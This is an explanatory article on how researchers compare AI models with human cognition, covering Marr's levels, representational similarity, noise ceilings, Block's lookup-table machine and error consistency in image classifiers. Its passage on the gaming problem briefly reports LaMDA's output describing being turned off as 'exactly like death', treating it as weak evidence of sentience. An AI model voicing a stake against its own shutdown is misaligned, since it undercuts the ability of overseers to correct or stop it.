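# Cognitive alignment between humans and machines: what it means for a model to respond like people and where the comparison misleads

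## What it means to say that a model responds like people

Cognitive alignment is how similarly an artificial intelligence (AI) model and people respond to the world. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists measure it by giving people and a model the same photographs, puzzles or sentences. They then compare the answers, the mistakes, the judgements about which things are similar, or the activity inside the model and inside a brain. In AI safety, "alignment" usually means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and a model could do well on one kind of alignment and badly on the other.

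Much of this work concerns vision, and most of the models are neural networks, which are programs built from many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections until the network produces the right outputs. In the simplest case, a person looks at a photograph and says "cat", and an image classifier, a network that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, also produces "cat". Saying that the two see the picture alike could mean at least four different things, and good evidence for one of them can be poor evidence for another.

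### Four claims about one photograph

The weakest claim is that the model is as accurate as people. A person and a classifier could each label 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly but make their mistakes on entirely different ones, and so give the same answer on only 800.

Behavioural agreement asks for more: the same responses to the same inputs, wrong responses included. The kind of mistake matters here as well as the number. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, imagine two systems of almost equal accuracy, one of which classifies bears as cats while the other classifies bears as books. Most people would find the first mistake easier to understand. (Two systems that are usually right will agree often for that reason alone, so researchers also use error consistency, which counts only the agreement beyond what the two accuracies predict.)

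A third claim concerns the model's internal states. When people judge similarity, they place a cat near other cats, fairly near dogs and a long way from cars. Representational agreement is the extent to which a model's internal states are organised this way, with either human judgements or brain activity as the standard. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines the general notion as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree.

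Shared mechanism is the further claim that a person and a classifier arrive at "cat" by the same kind of internal process. Both may pick out the outline of the ears and body, but the classifier could give the same label by relying on the texture of the fur or on the sofa.

In practice, one of these claims can be true of a model when another is false. In the research that Muttenthaler and colleagues review, object-recognition models that perform better often agree less well with human judgements, and models whose representations are closer to people's do not always behave more like people.

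### Marr's levels and two kinds of equivalence

Cognitive science had terms for this problem decades before anyone built a good image classifier. Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires three levels of description, and used a supermarket cash register to explain them. The top, or computational, level describes what the device does and why. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because shoppers expect that buying nothing will cost nothing and that the order of the goods will not change the bill. The middle, or algorithmic, level describes how it adds, including how it represents numbers and what procedure it uses to combine them, such as starting with the rightmost digits and carrying. The bottom level describes the hardware, which can differ even when the procedure is the same, as when a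 child adds with a pencil.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew a related distinction in the 1980s, between weak and strong equivalence. As Dawson (2013) defines the terms in *Mind Body World*, two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same input-output function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and the same architecture, meaning the same stock of basic operations. Weak equivalence falls far short of strong equivalence because infinitely many algorithms compute any given function. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn gives the example of computers, which do arithmetic correctly using binary numbers and shift operations, a very different method from the one schools teach. Dawson also describes PARRY, a 1970s program that simulated a patient with paranoia. It conversed by teletype while keeping track of three internal variables for fear, anger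 and mistrust. Forty psychiatrists read transcripts of its interviews alongside those of real patients and could not tell them apart better than chance.

Equal accuracy is a comparison at Marr's top level, but it does not establish even weak equivalence, because two systems with the same score may compute different functions. Behavioural agreement is a matter of degree, and it would amount to full weak equivalence only if the two systems agreed on every possible photograph. An experiment samples a few hundred or a few thousand. Even complete agreement would establish only what the systems compute, which is half of Marr's top level, and would leave open why they compute it.

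Representational agreement is harder to assign to one of Marr's levels. His middle level includes the choice of both representation and algorithm, so a match in representation covers at most half of that level. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) lists similarity judgements and error patterns as tools for the algorithmic level, but the geometry of a network's internal activity as a tool for the hardware level. A claim of representational agreement can therefore draw on evidence from both levels.

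Shared mechanism belongs to the middle level and corresponds to strong equivalence, though researchers dispute how strict that equivalence must be. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that Pylyshyn's standard is too strict for systems made from different materials, since a language model is unlikely to run the brain's algorithm and does not need to. They rename his standard "hard equivalence" and propose a looser one, under which two systems match if their activity shares features such as trial and revision or tolerance of uncertainty. Whether two systems use "the same kind of process" depends on how finely the processes are described, so two researchers can accept the same data and still disagree.

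Behaviour can give some evidence of the procedure behind it. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways when they are pushed to their limits or deprived of information. He and Tomaso Poggio gave up their first algorithm for seeing depth with two eyes because experiments on human perception gave evidence against it. Their second algorithm kept the same top-level theory and matched human perception better. Dawson lists errors, the relative time that different problems take, and intermediate steps as the usual evidence. In a classic study, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had a person think aloud for twenty minutes while decoding the letter sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. They turned the 2,186 words into a graph of 238 states of knowledge, then wrote a program of 14 rules that accounted for 75 to 80 percent of the graph. A program is much less likely to match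 a path like that by accident than to match a final answer.

### Representations, similarity matrices and linear fits

A representation, in Marr's sense, is a system for making certain information explicit. For example, thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals and 100101 in binary. Arabic numerals make powers of ten easy to spot and powers of two harder, while binary does the reverse. A neural network represents a photograph as a vector, which is a list of numbers computed at some stage before the network produces its answer. The vector may have thousands of entries, none of which need mean anything to a human reader.

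A network represents each input as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Researchers have no matching list for people, so they compare how each system relates the inputs to one another. For each system they build a similarity matrix, a table of how similar each pair of inputs is. With pictures of a cat, a dog and a car, there are three pairs to fill in. Suppose people rate the similarity of each pair from 0 to 10, and a toy network computes two numbers per picture: (5, 1) for the cat, (4, 6) for the dog and (0, 1) for the car. The first number tracks animal features and the second tracks the brightness of the background. The straight-line distance between two vectors then measures how similar the two pictures are to the network, with a smaller distance meaning higher similarity.

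| Pair | Similarity according to people | Distance in the network | Distance after a linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 8 | 5.1 | 1 |
| dog and car | 2 | 6.4 | 4 |
| cat and car | 1 | 5.0 | 5 |

Without adjustment, the network places the cat slightly closer to the car than to the dog, because the cat and car photographs share a background. The rank correlation between the network's ordering of the pairs and the human ordering is −0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement.

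The last column shows the result of a linear fit, which reweights and mixes a model's internal numbers to best predict human data. Here the best fit gives the second number no weight, which raises the correlation from −0.5 to 1 without changing the network. The human-like ordering was already in the network and easy to read out, but the researcher, not the network, chose to ignore the background, and the network's own labels may still depend on it. The effect can be large in real models. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that most of the vision models in one comparison had low agreement with people until a learned linear transformation narrowed the gap.

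A model with thousands of adjustable weights can fit almost anything, so a good fit means little unless the model also predicts data that the researchers held back. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) used this kind of test. Ninety-one people saw a new photograph on each of 120 trials and sorted it into one of two groups, learning a hidden rule (such as how metallic the object was) from feedback. The researchers extracted representations of the photographs from 86 networks. For every trial, they trained a linear model on the earlier pictures only and used its prediction for the next picture to predict the person's choice. Representations from 16 of the networks predicted people's choices better than the features that had generated the rule. The fitted models therefore captured something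 about how people generalise, but the result does not show whether any of the networks would use the same information in the same way when producing its own labels.

### Noise ceilings, and how a model can out-agree people

People do not agree perfectly about how alike a cat and a dog are. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) explains that, because of such disagreement, a model that makes one prediction for everybody cannot match each person's judgments. The noise ceiling is the best score a model could be expected to reach given this disagreement.

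Researchers estimate the noise ceiling with two bounds, which *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) describes. For the upper bound, they find the similarity matrix that best fits all the participants and score it against those same participants. For the lower bound, they leave one person out, find the best matrix for the rest, and test it on the person they left out. The upper bound overstates agreement because each person's data helped to make the matrix that predicts them. If *n* people answer at random, it still tends towards 1/√*n*, or 0.2 for twenty-five people. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) reports both bounds for brain recordings from the moments before any picture appeared, when participants had no picture to respond to. The upper bound averaged 0.128 and the lower bound 0.000. A phrase like "half of the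 noise ceiling" is therefore ambiguous unless it comes with the name of the bound. The data cannot reject a model that reaches the ceiling, but where the ceiling is low, this may only mean that the data are poor.

A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose people judge whether each of a set of blurred photographs shows a cat or a fox, and 80 percent give the more common answer on every photograph. Two people picked at random agree when both give the common answer or both give the rare one, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of the time. A model that always gives the common answer agrees with a random individual 80 percent of the time and with the majority 100 percent of the time. The model doesn't have to see better than any person to do this, because taking the majority answer removes individual variation from the target and the model's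 answers add none.

Real models can score higher than the reliability between humans. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) reports an experiment in which people and models chose the odd one out of three images. On one set of triplets, models that the researchers had tuned towards human judgements scored between 65.70 and 68.60 percent, while the reliability between humans was 61.92 percent. On another set, the models scored between 93.09 and 94.24 percent, against a human reliability of 89.21 percent. The paper attributes this to treating the majority response as the "correct" one for each triplet. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the same effect in simulations, especially when the human annotators were noisy. A fair human comparison scores one person against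 the majority of the others, just as one would score the model. In the cat-or-fox example, that gives 80 percent rather than 68.

### What the likeness is for

How much of all this a researcher needs depends on what the likeness is supposed to support.

A psychologist who wants to use the classifier as a scientific model of how people recognise cats needs more than successful prediction. Pylyshyn describes a box that emits electrical pulses. When a double pulse and a single pulse occur side by side, the double one normally comes first, and the order reverses only after one particular signal. It would be easy to write a program that predicts this, but we would learn almost nothing about the box from it. The box is sending English words in Morse code, and the pattern is the spelling rule "i before e except after c", which would disappear if the box switched to German. A model of the mind must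 share the mind's mechanism at a stated level of detail, and it must be tested with experiments whose results would differ if a rival mechanism were at work.

Researchers disagree about whether behaviour alone can decide between rival computational models. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that response times and verbal reports cannot do so unless the states in those models correspond to types of brain state. Psychologists once took certain human abilities as evidence that the mind manipulates symbols by rule. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that neural networks with similar behaviour now undermine much of that evidence.

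Others take human-like responses as evidence of a mind, perhaps a conscious one. That inference requires a theory of which facts about a system matter. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) sets out five levels at which one might look for consciousness: behaviour, computation, intrinsic causal structure, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's coupling with its environment. If consciousness requires only the right behaviour, weak equivalence could be enough. If it depends on the computation, shared mechanism is needed, and if it depends on either of the last two levels, comparing labels or similarity matrices cannot establish it.

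Engineers have a third use for human-likeness, as evidence that a model is reliable. Xu and colleagues argue that models in better alignment with humans are inherently more trustworthy. Supporting that claim requires a measure of the right answer that does not consist of human opinion, and such a measure is often unavailable. In the setting of *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021), researchers can observe how often two annotators agree but not how often either of them matches the true label. If everyone mistakes a particular fox for a cat, a model that agrees with them is wrong too. The claim also requires evidence that more likeness brings better performance, and performance may not rise steadily with likeness. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) found a U-shaped curve: models very like people and models very unlike them both learned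 new tasks from few examples better than those in between. The model does not need to share a mechanism with people for this purpose, since an engineer can test whether it classifies cats correctly. Likeness would be useful for untested photographs taken in conditions unlike those of the training data, but only if it predicted which ones the model gets wrong.

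## A lookup-table machine that answers like a person

A machine could hold a sensible conversation on any subject without doing anything that most people would call thinking. The philosopher Ned Block argued this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) by describing a machine that only looks up its replies.

Block was arguing against the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. In the version he found hardest to refute, a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. "Intelligent" here means having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than average. On this view, what happens inside the system matters only through its effect on what the system can say. Block wanted an example in which the internal workings plainly mattered beyond that effect.

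### How the machine works

In a test that lasts an hour, a typist can type only so much, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible typed conversations is enormous but finite. Block's imaginary programmers go through all of them and keep those in which the party who types second replies sensibly throughout. To make the replies convincing, they pretend to be a particular person. Block suggests his Aunt Bertha, answering questions at a teletype at her nephew's request.

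The machine only searches a list of stored conversations. When the judge types a first sentence, A, the machine finds every conversation that starts with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The judge then types C. The machine finds the conversations that start with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up. The judge can't expose the machine with a clever question, because the programmers have already written a reply to everything that anyone could type in the time. The same method works for a longer test, with a longer list. Block thought it would even work for a robot, since eyes that deliver pictures made of dots can deliver only finitely many sequences of pictures in a given time.

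He also described a smaller version that stores a tree of replies. The programmers write one reply to each possible opening, then one reply to each thing the judge could say next, and so on down the branches. If the judge had only ten sentences to choose from at each turn, a conversation of three exchanges would need 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 stored replies.

Block's verdict is that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it prints a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. In Pylyshyn's terms, such a machine could be weakly equivalent to a person, giving the same outputs for the same inputs, while sharing nothing of the person's procedure. (Strictly, Block shows only that the machine would answer sensibly, not that it would answer exactly as some real person would. He notes that programmers with a good enough theory of Aunt Bertha could close the gap.)

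### Objections to the machine

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine, and Block himself estimates how many conversations it would have to cover. The psychologist George Miller and colleagues had estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word English sentences. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense, a figure Block calls utterly arbitrary, and an hour's conversation takes a hundred sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree needs a reply only for each thing the judge might say, but over fifty turns that still comes to about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies.

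Block replied that he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and that a machine need only be conceivable to refute such a claim. He also doubted that a machine would have to be so big to imitate a person. People in a long test misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to match them might manage with a modest tree and some tricks like those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program. ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code by picking out keywords, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

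The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed adding the size limit to the definition of intelligence, making it the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion, in which each extra step multiplies the storage or search the system needs. Block seems right to reply that this concedes his point, because the definition now depends on how the system produces its answers. He also thought the amendment was unstable. People may not qualify if an intelligent system must avoid the explosion altogether, since human thinking may only postpone it for long enough to be useful. But if postponing it is enough, some variant of the table might qualify too.

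Block does not think the machine is unintelligent only because its cleverness came from its programmers. He encourages that reading with the story of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. But in a footnote he writes that an identical machine that came together by cosmic accident, with no programmers, would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary. He admits that he cannot say much about what richer processing consists of.

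Others object that the machine lacks a capacity that people have, because its table covers only an hour of conversation and a person can go on talking. Block replies that people have limits too, and that no human could pass a Turing test lasting five hundred years. His imaginary critic answers that a person with unlimited memory who never got bored or died could go on indefinitely, while any table must end somewhere. Block agrees, but to make this argument the critic has to separate memory from language processing, and both from motivation, and those distinctions depend on facts about internal workings.

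Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), rejects Block's conclusion more directly. He argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, makes it unintelligent. Block had considered one obvious weakness in that behaviour, that a table written last year can't answer questions about this morning's news, and replied that a castaway with no news for twenty-five years would be no less intelligent. Even if some other behaviour would reveal that the machine is unintelligent, an experimenter would have to find it, and most experiments sample very little of what a system can do.

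### Affirming the consequent

Block's machine is an extreme case of multiple realisability, the principle that very different mechanisms can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that neuroscientists who compare networks with brains often forget this principle. They give the example of two mantelpiece clocks that look identical and show the same time, although one contains cogs and the other a microchip. Nobody could learn how the digital clock works by opening the one with cogs.

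In their reconstruction, the faulty argument starts from the premise that if a model does what people do, it will correlate with human behaviour or brain activity. The model does correlate with them, so the argument concludes that it does what people do. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, the same mistake as concluding that it rained last night because the street is wet, when a cleaning lorry may have wet it. Reversing the first premise, so that correlation guarantees that a model does what people do, would make the argument valid, but the clocks show that the reversed premise is false.

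Guest and Martin add that the field does not apply the reversed premise consistently. If correlation guaranteed likeness, one clear difference between a model and people would show that the two had never correlated. Yet when a tiny alteration to a photograph makes a network label a panda as a gibbon, researchers usually conclude that the network needs different training or a different design, not that it was unlike people all along.

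Few researchers would say that a correlation proves anything about mechanism. Guest and Martin themselves quote papers that say only that a match "suggests" that a model "may" be a good analogy. So the natural reply to them is that a match is evidence, which can make a claim about mechanism more probable without proving it.

### How much agreement raises the probability

How far a result should move anyone's opinion depends on how often it would turn up if the hypothesis were false. Take some invented numbers. Before the test, the probability that a model shares the human mechanism is 0.2. A model that shares it will agree with people with probability 0.9. A model that does not will still agree with probability 0.6, because plenty of other methods give human-like answers to these questions. After the model agrees, the probability of a shared mechanism is

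(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 0.27.

Now suppose the experimenter finds a more discriminating test, one that systems without the shared mechanism pass only 10% of the time. The same calculation gives 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. If 20 of 100 models share the mechanism, we would expect 18 of those 20 to pass, along with 8 of the other 80, so 18 of the 26 models that pass would share it.

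| Test | Passes among the 20 that share it | Passes among the 80 that do not | Share of all passes with a shared mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undemanding | 18 | 48 | 18 of 66 (27%) |
| Discriminating | 18 | 8 | 18 of 26 (69%) |

Passing the second test is a stronger result than passing the first, even if the model agrees with people no more closely, because most of the alternatives would have failed.

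Repeating the undemanding test helps less than it might seem. If the tests were independent, a model would have to pass six of them to provide better evidence than one pass on the discriminating test. They are rarely independent, though, since whatever lets an unlike system pass one will often let it pass the next. Block's table passes every conversation test within its time limit, so no number of good conversations can count against the hypothesis that a system is such a table. What does count against it is the 10⁷⁵⁰ replies, which make the hypothesis hopeless before the test begins. The complaint about size therefore does little damage to Block's claim about the concept of intelligence, but it is an excellent reason to think that no real system works this way. (That still leaves every mechanism that is neither a giant table nor a human mind.)

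Guest and Martin anticipate the appeal to probability. They say that probabilistic inference is subject to the same constraints, and that inferring the best explanation has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. The second point is true but not very worrying, because nobody offers such an inference as a deduction. Their better argument is that choosing the best explanation works only if there are good explanations to choose from, and this field may not have any yet. The calculation above depended entirely on the 0.6 and the 0.1. To estimate them for a real experiment, someone would need to know which other mechanisms could pass the test and how common they are, and no one has a list of those mechanisms.

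They borrow an example from the philosopher John Norton to show what is missing. If one sample of a chemical element melts at a certain temperature, other samples will too, because they are alike in the relevant way. But the melting point of one piece of wax is a poor guide to that of the next, because "wax" covers various mixtures with different melting points. To generalise from a network to a brain, researchers need some fact that makes the two more like samples of an element than pieces of wax.

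### The contravariance principle

Cao and Yamins (2021) argue in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* that the difficulty of the task can be that fact. Their contravariance principle is that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, and so the more alike any two solutions are likely to be. They call one task harder than another if everything that solves the first also solves the second.

Their example compares two visual tasks: telling apart two simple shapes on a plain grey background, and sorting real photographs into a thousand categories. A network could do the first by counting dark pixels, or in many other ways, most of them useless for photographs. We therefore learn almost nothing about whether a network and a person use the same method when both can tell a square from a circle. Far fewer methods can recognise a chair from any angle, in any light and half hidden behind a table,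 so the calculation treats a hard task as one that systems that work differently from people seldom pass.

Cao and Yamins defend the inference with a passage from the philosopher Ronald Giere about the discovery of DNA's structure. A particular pattern of spots was very likely to appear on the X-ray photographs if Watson and Crick's model was right, and unlikely if the real structure was very different. Cao and Yamins argue that activity in the visual cortex is similarly difficult to predict. Networks trained only to label photographs predict it to some extent, which would be a strange coincidence if they had nothing important in common with the brain. They also point out that evolution has produced similar fins in several separate lineages.

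This is the strongest general case for expecting machines and people to converge. It also leads Cao and Yamins to recommend that experimenters start with the difficult, natural version of a task. Experimenters usually simplify a task to control it, but a simplified task allows too many largely unrelated solutions.

Cao and Yamins present the principle as a heuristic that will sometimes fail. Evolution may have settled on one of many possible solutions by accident, in which case there is no reason to expect a network to arrive at the same one. Brains also face limits on energy, growth and materials that networks do not. Cao and Yamins call the principle a tautology, but only part of it is. Adding requirements can never increase the number of solutions, but the solutions that remain need not resemble one another. A very demanding task could have only two solutions, and those two could have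 little in common. Cao and Yamins accept that how tightly a given task constrains its solutions is an empirical question.

Block's table is a problem for the principle too. If memory is unlimited, a harder task only requires a longer table, so making the task harder never rules the table out. Difficulty can force systems to converge only if something else limits their size.

### A theorem about minimal networks

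In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version of the principle for neural networks. The simplest networks they consider are stacks of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and then applies a simple non-linear function. The most common such function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

They define two ways for a layer in one network to match a layer in another. Weak alignment means that a linear fit plus a constant converts the first layer's totals exactly into the second's. Strong alignment means that the units in the two layers pair off, and each is a rescaled copy of its partner.

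By the first theorem, two networks that match up to a linear fit on a hard task must also match unit by unit. A ReLU unit puts a bend in the network's response where the unit's total crosses zero, and no linear fit can remove a bend. If two networks match up to a linear fit both before and after a ReLU layer, their bends must be in the same places, so their units must correspond. This applies only to units that the task uses, meaning those whose totals cross zero on the task's inputs and whose outputs the next layer uses. Yamins and Nayebi measure difficulty by *m*, the smallest number of used units with which a layer can solve the task to a given accuracy. In a layer of *d* units, at least a fraction *m*/*d* must match. For a layer of 100 units, the theorem guarantees at least 80 matches on a task that needs 80 units, but only 5 on a task that needs 5.

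That theorem assumes that two networks already match at neighbouring layers, and the second theorem explains why they might. If two networks match up to a linear fit at the last layer compared, and the layers before it contain no redundant units, then the units one layer earlier must match too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier layer in turn, which Yamins and Nayebi call "zippering". They conclude that convergence between networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks.

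The theorem depends on the conditions "minimal" and "sufficiently hard". Without minimality, one could add a block of layers that together pass their input along unchanged. If two otherwise identical networks had such a block, one near the bottom and the other near the top, they would produce identical outputs but fail to match layer by layer. Yamins and Nayebi prove that in minimal networks, counterexamples to the theorem are either impossible or so rare that randomly chosen weights would produce one with probability zero. Training does not choose weights at random, and although they see no immediate reason why it should favour the counterexamples, they leave the question open.

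The starting assumption is also stronger than behavioural agreement. Two classifiers can both choose "cat" for every photograph of a cat but give quite different scores to "fox" and "sofa", in which case their final layers need not match even up to a linear fit. Real networks match only approximately, so Yamins and Nayebi prove a second version that allows for error. The possible error in that version grows by some factor at each step upstream, and they have not worked out the factors for real networks. If the factor were 2, the squared error term in their guarantee would grow 1,024-fold over five layers, and the guarantee could easily become too loose to rule anything out.

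We also don't know whether brains are minimal. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that they are, because redundancy uses energy. For now, the theorem gives us reason to expect two minimal networks trained on the same difficult task to converge. Convergence between a network and a brain is still a hypothesis, but the theorem provides a possible mechanism for it, which a correlation alone does not.

The theorem also matters for measuring a match, because even strongly aligned networks can have different similarity matrices. The toy network described earlier, with one number for animal features and one for background brightness, placed the cat slightly closer to the car than to the dog. A second network that computed the same two numbers, but kept four copies of the animal-features number, would have distances of 5.4 between cat and dog, 9.4 between dog and car, and 10 between cat and car. It would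 order the pairs exactly as people do, even though the two networks contain the same information. The similarity matrices of networks that compute the same function can differ to almost any degree.

### When the training data come from people

Contravariance explains likeness as the result of a shared task. If a system has learned from records of what people say and do, a simpler explanation is that the training rewarded likeness directly. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch, who are concerned with sentience (the capacity to feel), call this the gaming problem in an essay on YFile (2023), York University's news site.

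Scientists who study animal pain look for behavioural markers of it. An animal may nurse a wound until it heals, or give up something it values to escape a stimulus, but only if the stimulus is severe enough. It may avoid a place where it was hurt and prefer one where it received a painkiller. Pain causes these behaviours in people, and an octopus has not learned to imitate pain from human data, so finding several of them in an octopus makes it more likely that the octopus feels pain.

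In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, leaked conversations with LaMDA, one of the company's language models, because he believed it was sentient. In one of them, the model's output described being turned off as "exactly like death for me". That would be good evidence of fear in a person, but it is weaker evidence in LaMDA, because the model was trained on many human descriptions of fear and designed to produce the kind of text a person would. Andrews and Birch stress that gaming requires no intention to deceive. Their other example is a robotic patient at Imperial College London that helps to train doctors by making pained faces when they press too hard. Nobody supposes that the robot feels pain when it registers pressure and converts it into an expression modelled on a human one.

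Andrews and Birch conclude that a marker open to gaming provides no evidence at all. The Ethics Blog (2025) also reports that behavioural markers are unreliable in systems trained on human data and cannot count as evidence of experience. By the arithmetic above, that is true only if the marker is equally likely with or without the feeling. This holds for the robot's grimace. For a language model it is more a matter of degree, because mimicry would be a weaker explanation for behaviour that the training neither contained nor rewarded. But such behaviour may be hard to find. Andrews and Birch imagine a model that answers a request for soldering-iron advertisements by complaining about its own misery. They argue that even this would prove little, because the training data include many discussions of how a machine might convince people that it feels, and would soon include their own essay.

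Andrews and Birch would rather look for features of a system's architecture that the system cannot game, such as the kinds of computation it performs. No current theory identifies these features. Theories of consciousness rest mostly on evidence from humans, which cannot separate what sentience requires from what only accompanies it in us. They therefore recommend studying animals in which sentience may have evolved independently, including octopuses, crabs and bees, to see which features recur.

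The problem extends beyond sentience. Most image classifiers train on photographs that people labeled, so we should expect them to give the labels people would. It is more informative when a classifier makes the same mistakes as people, unless those mistakes were already in the training labels. The clearest case is Centaur, a language model that researchers trained on people's choices in psychology experiments.

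### When unlike behaviour misleads

When a marker stops being evidence for something, it does not become evidence against it. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto"* argues that even if people attribute consciousness to chatbots for bad reasons, whether chatbots are conscious remains an open question. A model's failures need equally careful interpretation. Millière and Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), argue that language models can be "wrong for the wrong reasons" as well as right for the wrong reasons, and that researchers have paid far more attention to the second possibility.

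They describe two forms of the bias. The first, auxiliary oversight, is to treat a failure as proof that a model lacks an ability when something incidental, such as a confusing answer format, got in the way. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of having some ability, and that models with the ability pass the test 90 percent of the time and models without it 10 percent. A failure then lowers the chance that the model has the ability to 10 percent. If the format makes half of the able models fail, the same failure lowers it only to about 36 percent. This gives some support to the researchers whom Guest and Martin accuse of inconsistency. It may be reasonable for them to keep trusting a network after it mistakes a panda for a gibbon, provided they treat its successes as equally open to other explanations.

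People often get more generous treatment than machines. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging animals and machines against an inflated picture of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the idea to grammar tests, where linguists tend to blame a person's errors on distraction or limited memory and still credit the person with knowing the rule. If a model must be nearly perfect to get the same credit, the comparison is unfair. Researchers could excuse errors for both people and models or count them for both, as long as both take the test under matched conditions.

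The other form is mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a system which succeeds by an unfamiliar method is not really competent. Block explicitly rejected this assumption, though his argument can sound like an example of it. He imagined that we meet Martians, learn their languages, trade with them and enjoy their films, and then discover that their minds work on quite different principles from ours. Concluding from this that they were never intelligent would, he wrote, be "crude human chauvinism". He objected to his machine because all it does is search a list, not because it works differently from us.

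Researchers have to look inside a real model to find out which of these it resembles. Millière and Rathkopf recommend doing so, especially to check whether some incidental factor caused a failure, but they warn that this can also mislead. Researchers can often decode a feature from a large network's activity even though the network makes no significant use of it, so those who look for human-like parts may find some that matter little to how the network works.

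## Image classifiers that make some of the same mistakes as people

If different algorithms fail in different ways, as Marr observed, we can learn more about a classifier's method from its mistakes than from its correct labels. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) used this idea to develop a measure called error consistency. They adapted it from Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic social scientists use to compare two people's answers to a questionnaire.

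### Counting shared mistakes

Two observers, either of which may be a person or a network, label the same images. For each image, the researcher records only whether each observer was right or wrong. Observed agreement is the share of images on which both were right or both were wrong. Expected agreement is the share we would get if the observers made their mistakes independently. With accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂,

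expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 1 means the two observers fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than chance predicts. Suppose a person and a network each label 80 of 100 photographs correctly. Both are right on 70 and both are wrong on 10, so they agree on 80. Chance predicts agreement on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the photographs, so κ is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

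Suppose a second network labels 95 photographs correctly and the person made all five of its mistakes too. The person also made 15 other mistakes, so the two agree on 85 photographs, the most they could. Expected agreement is 0.77, so κ cannot exceed 0.08/0.23, or about 0.35. The first network scores higher than this, even though it made ten mistakes that the person avoided and the second made none.

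| Network's accuracy (person at 80%) | Highest possible agreement | Expected agreement | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The formula corrects for the agreement that high accuracy produces by chance, but κ still depends on accuracy. A network can therefore look less human merely because it has become more accurate.

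### Cats with elephant skin

Most of the networks in these experiments learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Many are convolutional networks (CNNs), which pass small filters across an image and combine the results over many layers. Researchers widely assumed that such a network recognised a cat by assembling edges into parts and parts into a whole animal. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested that assumption with pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture.

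They made 1,280 of these pictures with style transfer, a technique that repaints one image in the texture of another. One shows a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a standard CNN, gave the original cat photograph a 71 percent probability of being a tabby cat and the repainted version a 64 percent probability of being an Indian elephant.

People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of sixteen categories. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1 percent of the time. The other three networks ranged from 17.2 to 42.9 percent. (These figures leave out answers that matched neither, and a substantial fraction of the pictures seemed hard for people and networks alike.)

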